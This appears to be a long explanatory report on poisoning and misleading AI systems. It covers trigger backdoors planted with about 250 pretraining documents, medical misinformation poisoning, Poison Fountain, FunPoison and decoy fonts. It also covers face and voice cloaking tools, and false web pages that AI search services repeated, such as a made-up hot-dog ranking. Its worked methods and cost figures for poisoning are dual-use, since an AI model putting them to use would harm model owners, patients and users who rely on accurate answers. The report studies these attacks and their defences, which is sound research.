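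Training on examples that directly contradict the backdoor weakens it faster. The researchers gave poisoned models German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the training that teaches chatbots to behave well. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training on them nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia. Earlier research that they cite found that gibberish backdoors survived this kind of training, but the poison in that research made up as much as 0.1% of the data.

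The study shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model that has just finished pretraining, but not that they can affect a finished commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on such a chatbot, and their largest model was small by commercial standards.

The attack takes almost no skill, because anyone can write 250 documents. Getting them into a training set is harder. Anthropic argues that this difficulty was already the main limit on attackers, and that a person who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

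A backdoor of this kind would also put little general pressure on a model's owner, since customers would never type the trigger. It might help a site owner who wants to keep AI services away. Anthropic mentions that someone could put the trigger on chosen websites, so that a model breaks down whenever it retrieves a page from them. The poison would then withhold the sites' data until the model's owner learned the phrase and deleted it from the model's input.

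### Poison that has to compete with ordinary text

Most people who want to damage or steer a model care about how it behaves on everyday inputs. Their poison has to compete with all the clean text that affects the same behaviour. Later work on shifting a model's general behaviour finds that the proportion of poisoned data matters, although *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting the poison can sometimes strengthen its effect.

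Share also matters for a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They then measured perplexity on clean text, where a higher value means that the model predicts real language less well. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share, s:

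Δ ≈ C × s^a

The constant C and the exponent a changed with the model's size and the length of training. The exponent determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison gets scarcer. Simple theory predicts that a = 2, because a well-trained model is at a minimum of its loss, and a small step away from a minimum raises the loss in proportion to the square of the step. Ten times less poison would then do a hundred times less damage.

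The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which smooth theory of this kind can't explain. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme examples are responsible. Limiting the influence of any one extreme example protects a learner from poison, but the learner then learns less from the rare clean ones. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the best compromise gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when data are limited and 2 − 2/q when they are plentiful, where a larger q means that extremes are rarer. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison tenfold cuts the damage about threefold when data are limited and tenfold when they are plentiful.

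Even with an exponent of 0.5, a tiny amount of poison does little damage. Suppose that corrupting 10% of the training text raised perplexity by 10%. Corrupting only the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model would then raise it by about 0.04%, which no customer would notice.

### Medical misinformation

Poisoning a model with false claims about a single subject has a broader effect than a secret trigger but a narrower one than general damage. Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested this kind of poisoning in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They used the Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. TechSpot reports that the Pile mentioned these topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents.

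The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field with them. Models trained on the result repeated more misinformation about the chosen topics, and also gave more harmful answers about other medical subjects. The team then tried smaller amounts. In the best-known result, which Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

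The false articles compete mainly with other text about vaccines, so their share of that text matters more than their 0.001% share of the whole collection. If text about vaccines made up 0.1% of the collection, 1% of it would be false articles. Nightshade has the same advantage when it targets a single word. The researchers also estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed that the attack would need the same share of false articles, so the number of articles rises twentyfold with the amount of data. They did not train a model of that size to check the estimate.

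Patients would bear most of the harm from such errors, and few of them have any say in which model their doctor uses. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by a US government health-research agency, warns that poisoned models could compromise patient safety. A hospital might not notice the poisoning, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests. Further training and more careful prompts did not repair them.

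Comparing the medical statements in a model's output with a database of established facts worked better. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says the checker runs on ordinary consumer hardware. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers hidden instructions in retrieved pages and notes "often more pressing" than poisoned training data for tools that fetch documents.

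These results also suggest that misinformation is a poor way to bargain. An owner whose tests don't reveal the damage has no reason to make concessions, while patients are exposed to it from the first day.

### Poison Fountain

The members of Poison Fountain, a campaign that started in January 2026, want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" in general. The campaign's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species. According to Futurism, an anonymous insider told the technology site The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. They ask website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes a second aim, to draw attention to how vulnerable AI models are, which the campaign could achieve without damaging any.

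The argument for the project is that a few documents are enough to poison a model, crawlers will collect them, filters will miss them, and model owners will be harmed as a result.

**The finding that a few documents are enough may not apply to Poison Fountain.** SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* traces the idea to research in which small amounts of malicious data were effective. But the 250-document result is about a backdoor with a trigger, and the descriptions of Poison Fountain mention no trigger. Its faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the training set. The nearest laboratory evidence, from *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is discouraging for this approach. They fine-tuned a small code-writing model on Java functions damaged by an older tool, CoProtector, which can break the syntax, splice in parts of other programs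 or scramble names. The damage had a noticeable effect only when it covered the whole dataset, and not at 50%. The results may differ for code with subtle bugs, or for pretraining.

Supporters of the project plan to make up for this with volume, and hope to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At about four characters per token, that is 250 billion tokens, almost as much as the training set of the largest model that Souly and colleagues built. But the target counts what websites send out, so a page fetched by a thousand crawlers counts a thousand times, although each owner gets one page. Owners also routinely delete duplicates.

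Some crawlers will probably collect the poisoned pages, but a site may turn away those that follow robots.txt, the file in which a site asks crawlers to avoid certain pages. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for the forum software Discourse, adds the hidden links and by default also lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, so only crawlers that ignore the file reach them. This seems fair to owners who respect refusals, but it reduces the number of models that the project can affect. Even when a crawler collects a page, its owner may not train a model on it.

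TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter, clean and review their data long before training, which makes commercial models considerably harder to poison. A quick check may miss a logic error in code that looks correct. But model owners can collect as many examples as they like from Poison Fountain and train a detector on them, much as LightShed's makers did with Nightshade pictures. They can also run a piece of code to see whether it works, which isn't possible with a false statement about vaccines. Nobody has published a test of either method on Poison Fountain's output, so it isn't known whether that output would get through real filters.

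**Poisoned code could harm people other than the model's owner.** An owner whose new model writes bad code is likely to find out, because developers test a model's programming ability by running the code it writes. The owner then loses time and computing power, but can remove the suspect data or keep selling the previous version. Faults too rare to show up in those tests would reach programmers and then the users of their software. The campaign does not aim to weaken hospitals, banks or government agencies, but TechRadar expects the greater danger in their systems, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

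There is no known measured effect of Poison Fountain on any model. When it started, Futurism noted that nobody knew how widely websites would adopt it or how easily AI companies could filter out its code. Participants need control of a website and enough skill to add a link or install a plug-in, but no knowledge of machine learning. They must also trust the strangers who supply the poisoned material. Miasma, a program that traps scrapers in endless linked pages, can fill those pages with the fountain's text, but its makers warn that they don't control that text and cannot guarantee that it is safe.

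### FunPoison: working code that spoils training

Poison Fountain's code is useless to human readers, but some developers publish code for people to use and don't want anyone to train on it. FunPoison, a method from Xiao and colleagues, keeps the code working. It adds short fragments that compile and run without affecting the program's results, and places them where the program will execute them.

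The fragments do nothing when the program runs, but a language model trained on the code learns to predict every token in a function, including the pointless ones. It then begins to insert similar fragments into its own programs, where they often cause errors.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100,000 Java functions. They then gave it programming tasks and counted how often its first attempt passed every test.

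| Fine-tuning data | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Clean code | 38% |
| FunPoison in 10% of functions | 20% |
| The same fragments in 10% of functions, but in parts that never run | 38% |

Fine-tuning on the protected code left the model worse than no fine-tuning. The position of the fragments seems to cause the damage, because fragments in dead code had no effect (last row). In the 10% test, 755 of the 785 generated programs that contained a fragment failed. The method also worked on larger models. CodeLlama-7B scored 31% after fine-tuning on clean code and 23% after fine-tuning on poisoned code.

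The changes had little effect on people who use the code. Xiao and colleagues altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and the library still passed all 57,764 of its tests. In another test, programs ran about 2% slower on average. People who read or maintain the code, however, have to deal with lines that serve no purpose.

The two best filters found 41% and 54% of the altered functions, but models trained on the remainder still did worse than the original model. GPT-4 cleaned only 6% of 500 samples by rewriting them. A detector that the researchers trained specifically for FunPoison flagged all the clean code as well. These results are much better than Nightshade's against LightShed, but they come from FunPoison's own developers, and outsiders have had only a few months to attack it. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that the fragments are impossible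 to remove.

FunPoison isn't much use for damaging a company's main model, because a company that fine-tunes on the dataset and sees the model's score drop from 31% to 20% will throw the dataset away. That outcome suits someone who wanted to keep the code out of the model, so the poison can still serve as a form of data withholding. It can work without secrecy, and Xiao and colleagues recommend announcing it in the dataset's documentation and giving authorised users a clean copy. They advise against using it by default in collaborative open-source projects, where it could harm legitimate training.

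The method requires altering 10% of a dataset, which a company or research group can do if it publishes its own collection, but a programmer whose functions make up a thousandth of someone else's collection can't. Users also need solid programming skills, because each programming language requires its own fragments and safety checks. The researchers have tested the method only on Java, and not on models trained from scratch. Their largest models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones are likely to have.

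### Fonts that hide the real text

Writers can also change the text that a crawler copies without changing how the page looks to readers. ShieldFont, by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, is a free, open-source web font made for this purpose. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates its launch to October 2025. Sans AI, from RMIT University in Australia, also separates the underlying text from what readers see.

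ShieldFont replaces whole words by using an old feature of digital fonts, rules that swap some characters for others when a browser draws them. These rules usually make awkward pairs of letters look neater. Suppose the woman who wrote about bicycle gears puts her advice on her own website. The page's source code might read "loosen the chain", while the font makes the browser display "tighten the cable". Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* explains that most mass scrapers read the source code rather than the displayed page, so they would collect the wrong advice.

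Such fonts poison an owner's training data if the owner trains on the decoy words. They more dependably withhold the real words, since a few thousand altered pages would have little effect in a web-scale training set. No published experiment has measured how much real text these fonts keep from the large crawlers, or whether they change a trained model.

The method has two weaknesses. A crawler can take a picture of the page and use character recognition to read the words. This takes more computation than copying the source code, which might deter someone who collects billions of pages but not someone who wants one particular site. A crawler can also download the font, as every visitor's browser must. The font contains the rules that turn the decoys back into the real words, so the crawler could apply them to thousands of pages with little computation.

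The decoys also give the wrong text to software that people depend on. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, work from the source code, so they would speak the decoys. ShieldFont has a beta feature that gives them the real text, but a crawler may be able to collect that text too. A search engine that indexes the source code will list the page under words that readers never see, and may not show it to people who search for the real ones. Anyone who copies and pastes a passage gets the decoys. An AI service that retrieves the page could present the decoys to its users as the author's advice, which might be dangerous if the page is about brakes or medicine.

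ShieldFont requires no knowledge of machine learning, but users must be able to change both the fonts and the source text of their website. People who post on a forum or a social network usually can't do either, so the bicycle answer would stay unprotected on the forum where it was first posted unless the forum's operator adopted the font for everyone.

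## Laboratory tests on altered inputs: faces, voices and photographs

The woman who posted a holiday photograph has more control over it than over her forum answer, because she can alter its pixels before uploading it. She can also change her appearance when a camera photographs her later. Either change is meant to stop a face recogniser from matching the two pictures.

### How a recogniser finds a name

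In a face recognition system, software first finds each face in a new picture, called the probe, then crops it and aligns it to a standard position. A network called the feature extractor converts the face into a list of numbers, and the system looks for the most similar list in its gallery, a stored collection of lists with names attached. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, that many operators license the extractor instead of training their own.

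A common measure of similarity is the cosine. For lists of length 1, it is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Suppose that the extractor produced only two numbers, and that the holiday photograph became (0.6, 0.8) and a shop camera's picture of the same woman (0.8, 0.6):

similarity = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

The system names her if the similarity is above 0.7. If she had altered the holiday photograph to become (−0.6, 0.8), the similarity would be 0. She could also leave that photograph alone and wear something that turns the camera's picture into (1, 0), lowering the similarity to 0.6. The system then finds no match, or it names a stranger whose list is closer. Wenger and colleagues warn that such a mistake could harm the stranger.

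Fawkes and a similar program, LowKey, alter pictures that may enter the gallery. Make-up, patterned glasses and printed patches alter the probe.

### Early results against commercial services

In 2020, Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes with 82 photographs of one of their co-authors. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs to face-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii, then searched with the other 32, which were uncloaked. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition every time on Microsoft's service, 34% of the time on Amazon's and never on Megvii's. The researchers then computed new cloaks on a feature extractor they had trained to resist small perturbations, so that only more general changes would fool it. Those cloaks worked every time on all three services.

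Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, got much worse results for Fawkes in a larger test. They protected the gallery pictures of 100 of 530 celebrities, and for the Amazon test they added a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service recognised the protected celebrities in new, unaltered pictures.

| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery | Gallery with Fawkes | Gallery with LowKey |
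|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 best | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters because police often work from a list of candidates. By that measure, Fawkes gave almost no protection. Cherepanova and colleagues blame the original tests, which used a commercial gallery of only 50 pictures and relied mainly on general image classifiers instead of networks built for faces.

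LowKey searches for an altered picture x′ that does this:

maximise the average of d(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(x′)) and d(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(blurred x′)) over four extractors fᵢ, minus α × D(x, x′)

Here d is the squared distance between two lists, D estimates how different the pictures look to a person, and α sets the weight given to appearance. The program finds and aligns the face before it computes each list, as a commercial service does. Including a blurred copy forces the search towards broad changes that remain after blurring.

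Saving the pictures as compressed JPEG files barely weakened the protection, raising the rate at which Amazon's service included the right person among its 50 best matches from 2.4% to 3.8%. Large photographs were harder to protect. In a small test with full-size pictures of ten people, the rate was 32.5% even at the strongest protection setting. It fell to 11% when the gallery held only five pictures of each person, so posting fewer portraits helps.

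These tools also visibly alter the photographs. LowKey adds spots to the skin and changes its texture, while Fawkes can leave marks that resemble a moustache. When Cherepanova and colleagues made LowKey's changes somewhat smaller, Amazon's recognition rate rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

### Computing a change without the owner's model

Because trackers rarely publish their feature extractors, people who alter photographs have to compute the change on a substitute extractor and rely on it also working against the tracker's. According to Wenger and colleagues, 7 of the 30 tools they surveyed assumed full access to the recogniser, which is often unrealistic, and their developers had tested only 12 of the 30 on a system in real use.

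Cherepanova and colleagues used eight face recognisers of their own to measure how much less effective a perturbation is on recognisers it wasn't computed on. Without a perturbation, each recogniser placed the right person among the 50 best matches in about 97% of searches. A perturbation computed on one recogniser cut that to 0.4% on the same recogniser, but only to between 12% and 53% on the other seven. Computing the perturbation on four recognisers together worked much better, cutting the rate to between 2.4% and 4.2% on the other four. However, all eight were trained on the same collection of faces, so even the recognisers not used to compute the perturbation were very similar to those that were.

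A substitute must also receive the face in the same form as the tracker's extractor. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, read the code or descriptions of 13 protection methods. They found that researchers since 2022 had usually tested their methods by shrinking the whole photograph, or a box around the face, to the network's input size. Deployed systems instead align the face to a template and crop it.

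Parlayıcı and colleagues put 1,000 already protected portraits through this more realistic preparation. The success rate of a standard method fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of a method from their own earlier work fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three modern recognisers that neither method had used as a substitute, the standard method lost 90–98% of its measured protection and their own method lost 20–69%.

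Most of the loss came from resampling. Aligning a face recalculates its pixels on a new grid, which partly averages out a finely detailed perturbation tuned to the old one. Shifting the grid by half a pixel reduced the standard method's effectiveness by up to 55.5 percentage points, and the other method's by at most 3.5. Including alignment in the search for the perturbation removed most of the problem and raised effectiveness by 24 to 58 points against unfamiliar recognisers and a commercial service. LowKey had already included alignment in 2021, but later researchers left it out.

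Many researchers had also copied their similarity thresholds from earlier papers. Those thresholds should let about 1% of strangers pass as a match, but with whole photographs they let through 2.3% to 5.4%. A threshold that is too low produces more matches, both correct and false, so hiding looks harder than it is and impersonating someone looks easier. Published success rates for different tools are therefore a poor guide to choosing between them.

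### A fixed photograph and an improving recogniser

Even a perturbation that transfers well today may fail on a later recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with Fawkes, which people had already downloaded more than 500,000 times, and with LowKey. They used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, and in each of 20 runs a different celebrity played the user who alters every picture before posting it. The tools worked fairly well against an older recogniser, which misidentified protected users in 55–77% of new pictures, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

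The researchers then gave the tracker two ways to respond.

Anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey, so the tracker could adapt to them. It ran them on pictures of half the celebrities, then trained its extractor to give altered and unaltered pictures of the same person similar lists. The new recogniser made no more mistakes on protected users than on anyone else. A separate detector found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged had been altered.

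**Switching to a better recogniser.** Here the tracker knew nothing about the tools. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, produced a 100% error rate on the extractor its makers had used as a substitute, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

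Updating Fawkes does not strengthen the protection on pictures altered with an older version. When half of a user's pictures carried the first version and half carried version 1.0, the extractor that version 1.0 had defeated completely was wrong only 6% of the time, because it could match new pictures to the weakly protected half.

A tracker might hesitate to adopt a robust recogniser if it is less accurate on unaltered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues addressed this by running the most accurate recogniser first, and the robust one only when the first was unsure. Fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures went through both, and overall accuracy did not fall.

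Their test favoured the tracker in some ways, since the pictures were already aligned and only one person at a time used protection, but it also favoured the user, since they counted only the best match and assumed that the user had altered every picture. They found that a single unaltered picture, which a friend or an employer might post, can undo most of the protection. Shan and colleagues had reported a milder version of this problem, with protection falling below 39% once more than 15% of a person's pictures were uncloaked. They proposed a second account in someone else's name, with pictures cloaked to resemble the user's real face to a recogniser. This kept protection above 87% while fewer than 31% of the user's pictures were uncloaked, but only if the user knew the tracker's extractor.

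A tracker can also ignore every picture posted after these tools appeared and use older ones. Faces change slowly enough that pictures of someone at 20 can be used to identify them at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that it is already too late for most adults to hide this way, and that only legislation can help.

The makers of Fawkes wrote in 2020 that they were "under no illusion" about its being future-proof. One of them, Ben Zhao, told the news service of the University of Chicago's computer science department that countermeasures might work in the short term but that such tools would keep a significant role. In *SoK*, several of the makers later accepted most of the criticism. They wrote that no existing tool gave lasting protection and that a tracker that keeps adapting may eventually defeat any tool that alters the gallery. They suggested that photo-sharing platforms should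 protect everyone's pictures and do more to stop scraping. That would cover pictures that friends post, but it depends on a company's cooperation, which Fawkes was meant to make unnecessary.

### Make-up, glasses and printed patches

Changing the probe, the picture the camera takes, avoids the problem of old photographs. If the probe doesn't match the clear pictures in the gallery, it doesn't matter how many of them there are. The wearer also has the advantage of acting after the owner has chosen a recogniser.

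Researchers and artists have tried many disguises. The make-up project CV Dazzle, from 2010, aimed to stop software from finding a face at all. Others have printed patterns on spectacle frames, put a sticker with a computed pattern on a hat, and projected visible or infrared light onto the wearer's face. Printed T-shirts have hidden people from YOLOv2, a program that detects objects and people but does not identify individuals.

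A disguise has to work through a camera, which makes it harder to design than a change to a digital file. A printer can't reproduce every colour that the computation asks for. Shadows and coloured light change the rest, and the pattern stretches or disappears when the wearer turns. At a distance it may cover only a few blurred pixels, and video compression then discards fine detail. The standard remedy is to compute one pattern for many simulated conditions:

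maximise the average of L(θ, t(x + δ), y) over many conditions t

Each transformation t imitates a particular combination of light, angle, distance and printing. The resulting pattern is a compromise between these combinations, and it usually has to be bolder than one made for a single digital picture. Blur alone can have a large effect. When Cherepanova and colleagues computed digital perturbations without allowing for blur and then blurred the pictures, recognisers identified 13–23% of people at the first attempt. With perturbations that allowed for blur, recognisers identified 1% or fewer.

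Physical disguises such as glasses, hats and sweaters have fooled realistic systems, but Cherepanova and colleagues say the disguises don't work consistently across environments. Shan and colleagues say these items are conspicuous and that their designers needed full access to the recogniser. The need for access weakens the advantage of moving second, since a wearer can't adapt to a recogniser she can't inspect, and a system update may stop her glasses from working without her noticing. She also has to wear them wherever there might be a camera.

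People can conceal their faces without any computation. Wenger and colleagues describe a Chinese artist who, in 2020, used a map of street cameras to guide people past them with their heads turned away. A mask or hat hides part of the face from any recogniser, including future ones, but also from friends.

### Voices and edited photographs

A voice-cloning program also uses an encoder to turn its input, a short recording of a speaker, into a list of numbers. A synthesiser then uses those numbers to produce new sentences in the same voice. AntiFake, which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis introduced in 2023, perturbs a recording so that the encoder produces numbers that represent someone else's voice. The researchers tested it on five synthesisers and reported a protection rate above 95%, even for models they had not used to compute the perturbation.

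*De-AntiFake* (2025) tested this kind of protection against a cloner who cleans the recording first. Existing cleaning methods removed much of the perturbation, but what remained still made the clones worse. The researchers then added a step that uses the sequence of speech sounds to bring the recording closer to natural speech, and got better clones. AntiFake may therefore stop someone who feeds a posted clip straight into a cloning program, but it protects much less against someone who cleans the clip first.

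PhotoGuard, which researchers at MIT presented in 2023, aims to stop people from using AI to edit photographs of other people, for example to place them in a scene that never happened. The editing program encodes the photograph, changes it to fit a written prompt and decodes the result. The simpler version of PhotoGuard disrupts the encoding. A more powerful version targets the finished edit, but takes much more computation.

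*JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported that perturbations added to images to block AI editing don't survive JPEG compression, which takes seconds to apply. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested several protection methods on photographs and artworks. In most cases the edited picture still matched the prompt, and the added noise sometimes made it match more closely. PhotoGuard's makers had argued that the companies behind the editing models should support the protection, since individual users can't keep it working as models change.

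### Failures that users can't see

Running a ready-made tool takes almost no skill. In the Fawkes app, a person selects some photographs and presses a button, as BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* demonstrates. LowKey came with a web page for the same purpose. On one graphics card, LowKey took an average of 32 seconds per picture and Fawkes 54, so 200 pictures would take LowKey a little under two hours and Fawkes three. Devising a new tool requires specialists. LowKey's makers trained eight recognisers on more than five million pictures before they could choose their substitutes.

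A cloaked photograph looks the same to its owner whether or not it fools a tracker, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that users can't query the tracker's recogniser to find out. Someone who posts a picture only because she trusts the cloak may learn that it failed when a stalker finds her. Cloaking may also attract attention, because a tracker that detects cloaks can identify people who are trying to hide, and the police might take an interest in them.

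### Test-time collective action

People can see a failure when a service shows them its answers. Suppose that a photo-sharing site tags pictures automatically, and that its classifier makes far more mistakes on some users' pictures, which then don't appear in searches. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, propose that users correct these mistakes themselves, without waiting for the site to retrain anything:

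1. Members of a group send public pictures to the classifier and record how likely it considers each label.
2. From these answers, the group trains five substitute models to imitate the classifier.
3. For each label that the classifier handles badly, the group computes one perturbation on the substitutes.
4. Members add the perturbation for the correct label to their own pictures before they upload them.

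The usual adversarial example raises a model's error. This one lowers it:

minimise the average of L(θ̂, x + δ, y) over pictures x with the label y, for δ in the allowed set S

Here θ̂ stands for the parameters of the substitutes. Because the same δ has to work for every picture with that label, a member can use it without sending any queries of her own.

Bhange and colleagues simulated this on a collection of small pictures with 100 labels. They took the ten labels on which the classifier performed worst and treated 1,000 test pictures as belonging to 1,000 users. For comparison, each user also acted alone, trying small changes to her own picture until the classifier labeled it correctly or she reached a limit on queries.

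| Limit per user | Accuracy, acting alone | Accuracy, acting together | Queries if all 1,000 act alone | Queries by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.1% | 57.1% | 92,000 | 500 |
| 700 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 575,000 | 1,900 |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 1.5 million | 14,300 |
| 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | 2.3 million | 22,000 |

With a limit of 100 queries each, five members could collect the 500 answers the group needed, and all 1,000 users could then benefit. At every limit up to 2,500, three to six members were enough to match a user working alone. The group's accuracy stopped rising at about 83%, while a user with thousands of queries could do better by tailoring a change to her own picture. A more efficient solo method also reduced the group's advantage, and at a limit of 500 the group needed 37 members instead of three to match it.

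The substitutes' perturbations helped even though, on this collection, the substitutes never agreed with the classifier on more than about 42% of pictures. Small substitutes also worked against larger classifiers. But the public pictures came from the same collection as the classifier's training data, and the classifier returned its full list of probabilities. Real groups may have neither advantage, and they would have to start again whenever the owner replaced the model.

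An owner could resist by adding random noise to the classifier's inputs and training it to cope with the noise. In the tests, this reduced but did not eliminate the benefit, and it made the classifier less accurate on the pictures whose tags the group wanted to correct. Bhange and colleagues expect owners to have little reason to resist, since both sides want correct tags. Their interests would diverge if the classifier were used to allocate something scarce, such as loans.

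An owner may also worry that a dishonest user could choose a perturbation for a false label. Even on a blank white picture, one of these perturbations made the classifier rate its label as more likely, so the perturbation itself partly determines the answer. On the object pictures, false labels worked much less well than correct ones. On a classifier that predicts gender from faces, perturbations for the right label succeeded almost every time, but those for the wrong label also succeeded on 65–85% of pictures.

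The method made the gender classifier more accurate for the groups it had served worst, but some people object to any program that assigns them a gender from a photograph. Bhange and colleagues accept that correcting the classifier's answers does nothing for these people, and that refusing or contesting its use may serve them better.

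## Field tests: misleading AI services already in use

Almost all the tests so far used models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. People can also mislead commercial AI services already in public use. The easiest way is to publish something false and wait for a service to find it, which involves no perturbations or training data.

### How a false page gets into an answer

An AI search service answers by retrieval, as in the earlier example of the slipping bicycle gears. It searches for the question and pastes what it finds into the model's input. The results come from an index, a stored copy of the web that the search engine keeps updating, and the model often receives only a short extract from each page. The service then adds links to its sources. According to the help pages of the search engine DuckDuckGo, its Search Assist feature links each answer to one or two sources.

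The answer therefore depends on three things:

answer = f(θ, question, retrieved pages)

A false page changes only the last item and leaves the model's parameters, θ, as they are. It can alter an answer as soon as the search engine has indexed it, and it can lose its influence just as quickly if other pages start to rank above it.

For a planted claim to appear in an answer, the search has to return the page and the model has to repeat what it says. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, write this as a product:

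P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention, if the page is returned)

The first factor is high when few other pages address the question. The second depends on the model and on how plausible the claim is.

### The hot-dog ranking

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist, and included real colleagues only with their permission. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes his account of what followed. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the AI answers at the top of Google Search) were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

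Despite the title of Schneier's post, the page almost certainly worked through retrieval, because training and releasing a new model takes far longer than a day. Germain noticed that the answers sometimes described the ranking as a possible joke, but seemed to treat it more seriously for a while after he edited the page. This change also points to retrieval, because the edit could not have affected parameters fixed months earlier.

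His question was very unusual. Gizmodo points out that Google's figures for searches on the topic are a flat line, which makes it easy for a single page to dominate. The search had little else to return, and no page contradicted the ranking. This is the retrieval version of the rare signal in the theory of collective action, which worked because hardly any ordinary data competed with it. The trick is weak evidence about questions such as which phone to buy, where one page competes with thousands. It is better evidence about questions on a small business or a little-known person, where a false page would also have few rivals and could do damage.

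The error lasted at least a couple of weeks on AI Overviews. The Donut's newsletter item *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick still worked there. A day later, a reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok, another chatbot, about the champion and got a reply saying that Germain had published a deliberately fake article in early February and mentioning the press coverage. Retrieval supplied this correction, as it had the error, because journalists had by then published articles about the hoax on a previously empty topic.

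Nobody lost anything by believing the ranking. Google and OpenAI suffered some embarrassment, as Germain intended. He wanted to show that the same method could spread more serious falsehoods.

### The rabies story

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI models will pick them up. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the group started in January 2026 and has 45,000 subscribers. One of the group's favourite falsehoods is that US Vice President JD Vance has died of rabies. In June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist falsely told users that both Vance and President Donald Trump had died of rabies.

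The story reached the answer indirectly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI and based its story on the group's posts. Tom's Guide mistook it for an official news channel, so the site can evidently mislead people too. The size of the group may have mattered less than this one article, which looked like independent confirmation of the joke.

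The question again made the error more likely. The screenshot Futurism published shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he did. An ordinary question about the president's health would have brought up many genuine reports.

WKNA49 gave 7 June as the date of Trump's supposed death, and the press noticed Search Assist's false answer on 25 June. If the article appeared on 7 June, the error lasted at most 18 days before journalists found it, and perhaps much less. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the result and planned updates to the feature. Tom's Guide confirmed that the answer was gone.

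The campaign targeted AI companies in general but embarrassed a small search engine. Dellinger (2026) explains in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo relies on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The incident did not change those models, and their owners had nothing to repair. At most, they learned of a weakness in a customer's product. DuckDuckGo had been winning users by promoting a version of its search engine without AI, and Dellinger thinks the episode could undermine trust in its results.

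### How often 13 words are enough

Both stories describe successes, and nobody counted the failures. Members of r/poisonai have invented hundreds of other facts, most of which may never have appeared in an AI answer. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell measured a success rate under controlled conditions.

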